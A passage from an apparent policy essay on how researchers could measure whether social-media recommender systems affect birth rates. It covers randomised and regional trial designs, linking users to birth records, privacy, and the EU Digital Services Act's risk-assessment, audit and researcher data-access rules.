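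Meta's safety measures for American teenagers would be a good candidate for measuring an effect on births. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) reports that Meta has agreed to default time limits and restrictions on late-night use as part of a legal settlement, subject to court approval. Less time on the app might mean more time with friends and possibly more teenage pregnancies, or it might make no difference. American girls aged 15 to 19 had 11.7 births per 1,000 in 2025, so detecting a 5 percent change would take about 530,000 girls per group, before allowing for similarities between girls in the same region. That would be feasible if Meta introduced the limits state by state in random order. If it introduces them everywhere at once, researchers will face the same difficulty as with *16 and Pregnant*.

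### Linking users to birth records

A regional trial needs no information about individual users, because official statistics already count births by the mother's place of residence. In a holdout, researchers have to find out which users had a baby. Asking them would miss those who had closed their accounts or stopped replying, and changing the feed might itself cause some people to leave.

Birth registers cover everyone. The platform could send a statistics office a list of people's names and dates of birth, each marked as group A or B, but no record of what they had watched. The office would match the list to the register, count the births in each group, and return only the two totals, so the platform would not learn who had a child.

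The matching would be imperfect because many people use nicknames or false birthdays online. If the office misses a fifth of births in both groups, the percentage effect stays the same, but the trial needs about 25% more women. Matching a fifth of the users to strangers is worse, because the strangers' births dilute the measured effect by a fifth and the trial then needs over 50% more women.

### Test accounts and donated histories

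Measuring what a recommender shows people is much easier than measuring its effect on births. Auditors can create hundreds of accounts with the same stated age and location, program half to linger on videos of babies and half to skip them, and count the family posts each account receives. They would need about 3,800 posts from each group to distinguish a feed with 12 percent family posts from one with 10 percent, and more in practice because posts shown to the same account tend to be alike.

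Test accounts can reveal whether a change in ranking promoted one kind of family content, and how quickly a feed responds to a passing interest. But automated accounts lack a real user's friendships, changing interests and purchases, so their feeds may differ from any real person's. An auditor with access to the platform's own systems could do better by taking the posts available to a sample of real users on one day, scoring them with the old and new ranking weights, and comparing which posts come out on top. Outsiders can't do this reliably even for X, because some of the parts that filter and rank its posts are unpublished.

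Real users can also donate their viewing histories, as the volunteers in the six-month trial did. Researchers can combine these histories with surveys or, with the donors' permission, birth records. Any link between what donors saw and their survey answers or births would still partly reflect their own tastes, so donated data are most useful within a randomised trial, where they can show whether a new ranking changed what people saw enough to make an effect on births plausible.

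### Outcomes that change sooner

Researchers could get quicker answers by measuring the steps that come before a birth. Plans for children are the easiest to study, because researchers can ask everyone about them, whereas few people have a baby during a trial. X's ranking shifted some political opinions by about 0.1 standard deviations. A trial could detect a shift of that size in plans for children with about 1,600 people in each group, or a shift of 0.03 standard deviations with about 17,000.

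Detecting a change in new relationships or in time spent with friends would take fewer people than detecting a change in births. If 10 percent of single women move in with a partner each year, detecting a 5 percent relative change in that share would take about 56,000 women per group, roughly half as many as for births. If people spend an average of 40 minutes a day with friends, with a standard deviation of 90 minutes, detecting a 10 percent change would take about 8,000 people per group. These inputs are invented, and the estimate for time with friends assumes one diary day per person. Collecting several days from each person would lower the number needed.

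A change in an early measure may not lead to a change in births. A trial could also miss a real effect by using the wrong early measure. The radio campaign in Burkina Faso, for example, would have appeared to fail if researchers had only surveyed people about their ideal family size.

Test accounts and surveys are therefore a sensible first step. If a new ranking barely changes how many families people see, how long they stay online or what they plan, it is unlikely to have much effect on births, and a trial with millions of women would be hard to justify. A large holdout or a staggered launch becomes worthwhile if one of these measures does change.

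### Consent and privacy

Platforms constantly test new features on some of their users, usually without asking each of them. An experiment on births needs stronger safeguards, because having a child, or not having one, can't be undone. Such an experiment is also hard to stop in time, because a change in conceptions shows up in births only about nine months later, and the experiment will have kept affecting conceptions until then.

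Researchers can ask individual volunteers for consent, but volunteers differ from other users, and telling them that a trial is about births may change how they think about having children. In a regional trial, researchers can't get consent from everyone affected, such as people who don't use the app but whose partners do. The easiest regional trial to defend would only vary when each region gets a change the platform had already planned, so nobody would get a feed designed to alter how many children they have. It would also have an independent ethics committee and a public announcement.

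Birth records are also sensitive, because information about a pregnancy could harm a woman if it reached her employer, her family or, where abortion is illegal, the police. A platform that received individual records could train its recommender on them and use it to target births. This is a strong reason to give platforms only totals.

European privacy law gives platforms a reason not to investigate whether their recommenders affect births. In September 2026, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, adopted guidelines on how that law applies to online platforms. *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) does not rule out that recommending particular content to someone could count as an automated "decision", notably when it can have serious consequences for that person. The law restricts such decisions, and a platform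 that proved its ranking altered births would be supplying evidence of serious consequences.

The guidelines also advise platforms to stop collecting data for profiling while a user has chosen a feed not based on profiling. Data on a holdout group using such a feed would have to come from registers or volunteers instead of the platform's usual tracking.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

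The EU's Digital Services Act imposes its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, lists Meta, X, Google and TikTok among the companies affected, and notes that the European Commission added ChatGPT, Roblox and Reddit in August 2026. The Commission enforces these duties and can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking them. The maximum fine for TikTok's owner, ByteDance, would be about $11 billion, based on the $186 billion in revenue it reportedly hoped for in 2025.

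Under Article 34, each company must assess the "systemic risks" that arise from its service, including its algorithms. It must do so at least once a year and before introducing a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. Article 35 requires it to take reasonable steps to reduce the risks.

Article 37 requires an independent audit every year. The company must give its auditors access to all relevant data and premises, and must not try to influence the auditors, according to Prighter's online copy of the Act, *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. Article 40 gives regulators access to the data they need to check compliance, and lets approved researchers request data for studies of systemic risk.

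This timetable suits risks that appear quickly. A company that assesses a new feed before launch can't have observed its effect on births. If the feed launches in March, the first affected births will come in December. The assessment would have to rely on test accounts, surveys and the results of earlier holdouts.

### Are births a systemic risk?

The Act's list of systemic risks covers illegal content, fundamental rights, elections and public debate, public security, gender-based violence, public health, the protection of minors, and serious harm to people's physical or mental well-being. It does not mention birth or marriage rates, though some of the listed risks could cover part of the subject.

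The most promising phrase is in the Act's official text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022), which includes negative effects on the right to "respect for private and family life". This right mainly protects people from interference in their families and doesn't set a desirable number of children. A regulator could reasonably use it against a platform that secretly promoted or suppressed posts to influence people's decisions about having children, whether or not the birth rate changed.

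In practice, regulators and platforms have read "private and family life" more narrowly. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), made up of national regulators, publishes a yearly report on the main risks. Its second report, from July 2026, discusses private and family life in terms of stalking, the publication of people's personal details, and surveillance apps that abusive partners use. It also describes parents earning money from videos of their children as a threat to the children's privacy, but it does not mention births or marriage.

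Public health could cover false claims that contraception causes sterility, since the Board's report includes health misinformation in general. Well-being could cover a feed that keeps people online so long that they lose touch with friends. In both cases, though, the risk would be the misinformation or compulsive use, and any effect on births would be a consequence.

Births themselves are hard to treat as a risk because the Act concerns "negative effects", and people disagree about which changes in births are negative. A fall in unwanted teenage pregnancies is good for the teenagers, even though it lowers the birth rate. If a feed persuades a couple to have a third child they later regret, the birth rate rises and the couple are worse off. A regulator who treated every fall in births as harm would be adding a population policy to the Act.

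Bernard (2024), in *Reading the Systemic Risk Assessments for Major Speech Platforms*, calls the Act's list of risks non-exhaustive and notes that Meta added a category for deceptive and misleading content. A platform could therefore voluntarily assess its effect on family formation, but it could also argue that no effect is foreseeable because there is so little evidence of one.

Dating services have the recommenders most directly involved in forming couples, but they are not subject to Articles 34, 37 or 40. The Board's report covers only social media, marketplaces, pornographic sites, search engines, Google Maps and Wikipedia, and none of the three services added in August is for dating.

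### What assessments and audits examine now

The companies' 2026 reports mostly cover subjects other than family life. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that child safety dominated and that generative AI, age checks and scams were also common themes. Snapchat added the risk of criminals recruiting children, and TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year. Google added unhealthy relationships with chatbots, a risk closer to family life.

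Recommenders appear in the assessments mainly as something that makes other harms worse. In the reports the Board summarised, platforms and campaign groups warned that ranking for engagement can encourage compulsive use and spread misogyny or false health claims. Pornographic sites reported that their recommendations could contribute to addiction and sexual dysfunction. These problems might well affect couples, but the Board presents them as health issues.

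The Commission has recently focused on feed design. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok's endless scrolling broke the Act by pushing users into "autopilot mode". In July it made a similar finding against Facebook and Instagram that also cited personalised recommendations, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026). On 6 November it announced another against TikTok. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes "rabbit holes", in which the feed shows more and more videos about sadness, isolation or body image to someone who shows interest in them.

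The November finding is the most relevant to family content, because the same mechanism could fill a woman's feed with videos about traumatic births after she watches one. The Commission criticised TikTok's risk assessment as well as its safeguards, so it may expect platforms to study how repeated exposure affects people. But the Commission is concerned with mental health, and its finding is not yet final.

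An auditor can find against the company it audits. Pornhub again refused to check the age of all its visitors, arguing that they would move to less safe sites and that the checks would threaten adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected this argument and rated the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. But an auditor checks whether a company has met its obligations under the Act, so a company can pass its audit without considering births unless they count as a systemic risk.

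The assessments also contain little that would help estimate an effect. Scott and Jahangir point out that the assessments do not establish whether users are safe. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) called for consistent and reliable metrics, and *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) criticised the Board's first yearly report for summarising what platforms and others had already published instead of examining it. Listing possible harms without measuring them would be no more useful for births than it is for mental health.

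### Who can get the data?

Researchers outside the companies have fewer sources of data than they used to. X ended free access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed its research tool CrowdTangle in 2024. In September 2026 a British taskforce concluded that researchers still face significant barriers to data access (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

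Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act was meant to help researchers get data from platforms. It offers one route to public data, such as posts, and another to data that only the company holds. A study of ranking would need the second. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data, and publish their results free of charge, according to *Vetted Researcher Data Access* by Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator. The regulator decides most applications because most of the big platforms have their European headquarters in Ireland.

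The EU process for giving vetted researchers access to platform data opened in October 2025 and has been slow. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most concerned social media, on topics such as illegal content, advertising and AI features. Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS told a conference in mid-September that regulators had not yet approved any. One team applied for TikTok data on the first day and was rejected in February. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) explains that the application failed on five of the seven criteria, including proof of the team's independence and its plans for keeping the data secure.

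A study of births would also have to satisfy the regulator that it contributes to the understanding of systemic risks. *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a guide by the law firm Matheson, describes this evaluation as complex. Researchers would probably have to present their work as a study of well-being, health misinformation or the right to family life, and measure births as one outcome among several.

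The Act also gives researchers access to data that a company already holds, but it does not require the company to run an experiment. Bruns reports that researchers have asked for the results of the tests that platforms run on their own features. These results would be the most valuable data to obtain, because a company that has kept a random group of users off a feature for several years has already done the difficult part of the experiment, and a statistics office could then count the births in each group.

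### The platforms' objections

During the debate over Article 40, platforms argued that their data were highly sensitive and that researchers might handle them carelessly, and they wanted researchers held accountable for any misuse. Weller replied that the same companies regularly sell such data. This weakens the platforms' argument, but a leaked file linking people's viewing histories to their pregnancies would still do serious harm, no matter who leaked it.

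Companies also object to revealing trade secrets, and regulators have to weigh this when they consider an application. The weights in a ranking formula are valuable to competitors and to spammers who want to exploit them. But researchers can study the effect on births without the weights if they know who had which version of the ranking, and when.

Some companies dispute the regulators' findings or their right to regulate them. A TikTok spokesperson called the February finding "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). Amazon and the fashion retailer Zalando went to court to avoid the strictest duties, lost, and have appealed.

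A platform could reasonably object that a study of births would be expensive and probably inconclusive. Keeping millions of users on an older feed for five years costs advertising revenue if the newer one holds their attention better. If the study found no significant effect, critics could say it was too small, and if it found one, the company might be blamed for a decline in births that has many causes.

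Platforms could meet most of these objections with a cheaper first step, which is to publish a log of major ranking changes that briefly describes each change's purpose and gives the date it reached each region. The log would contain no personal data or weights, and researchers could compare it with public birth statistics. A change introduced gradually for technical reasons would give them a natural experiment, and one introduced to regions in random order would give them a trial.
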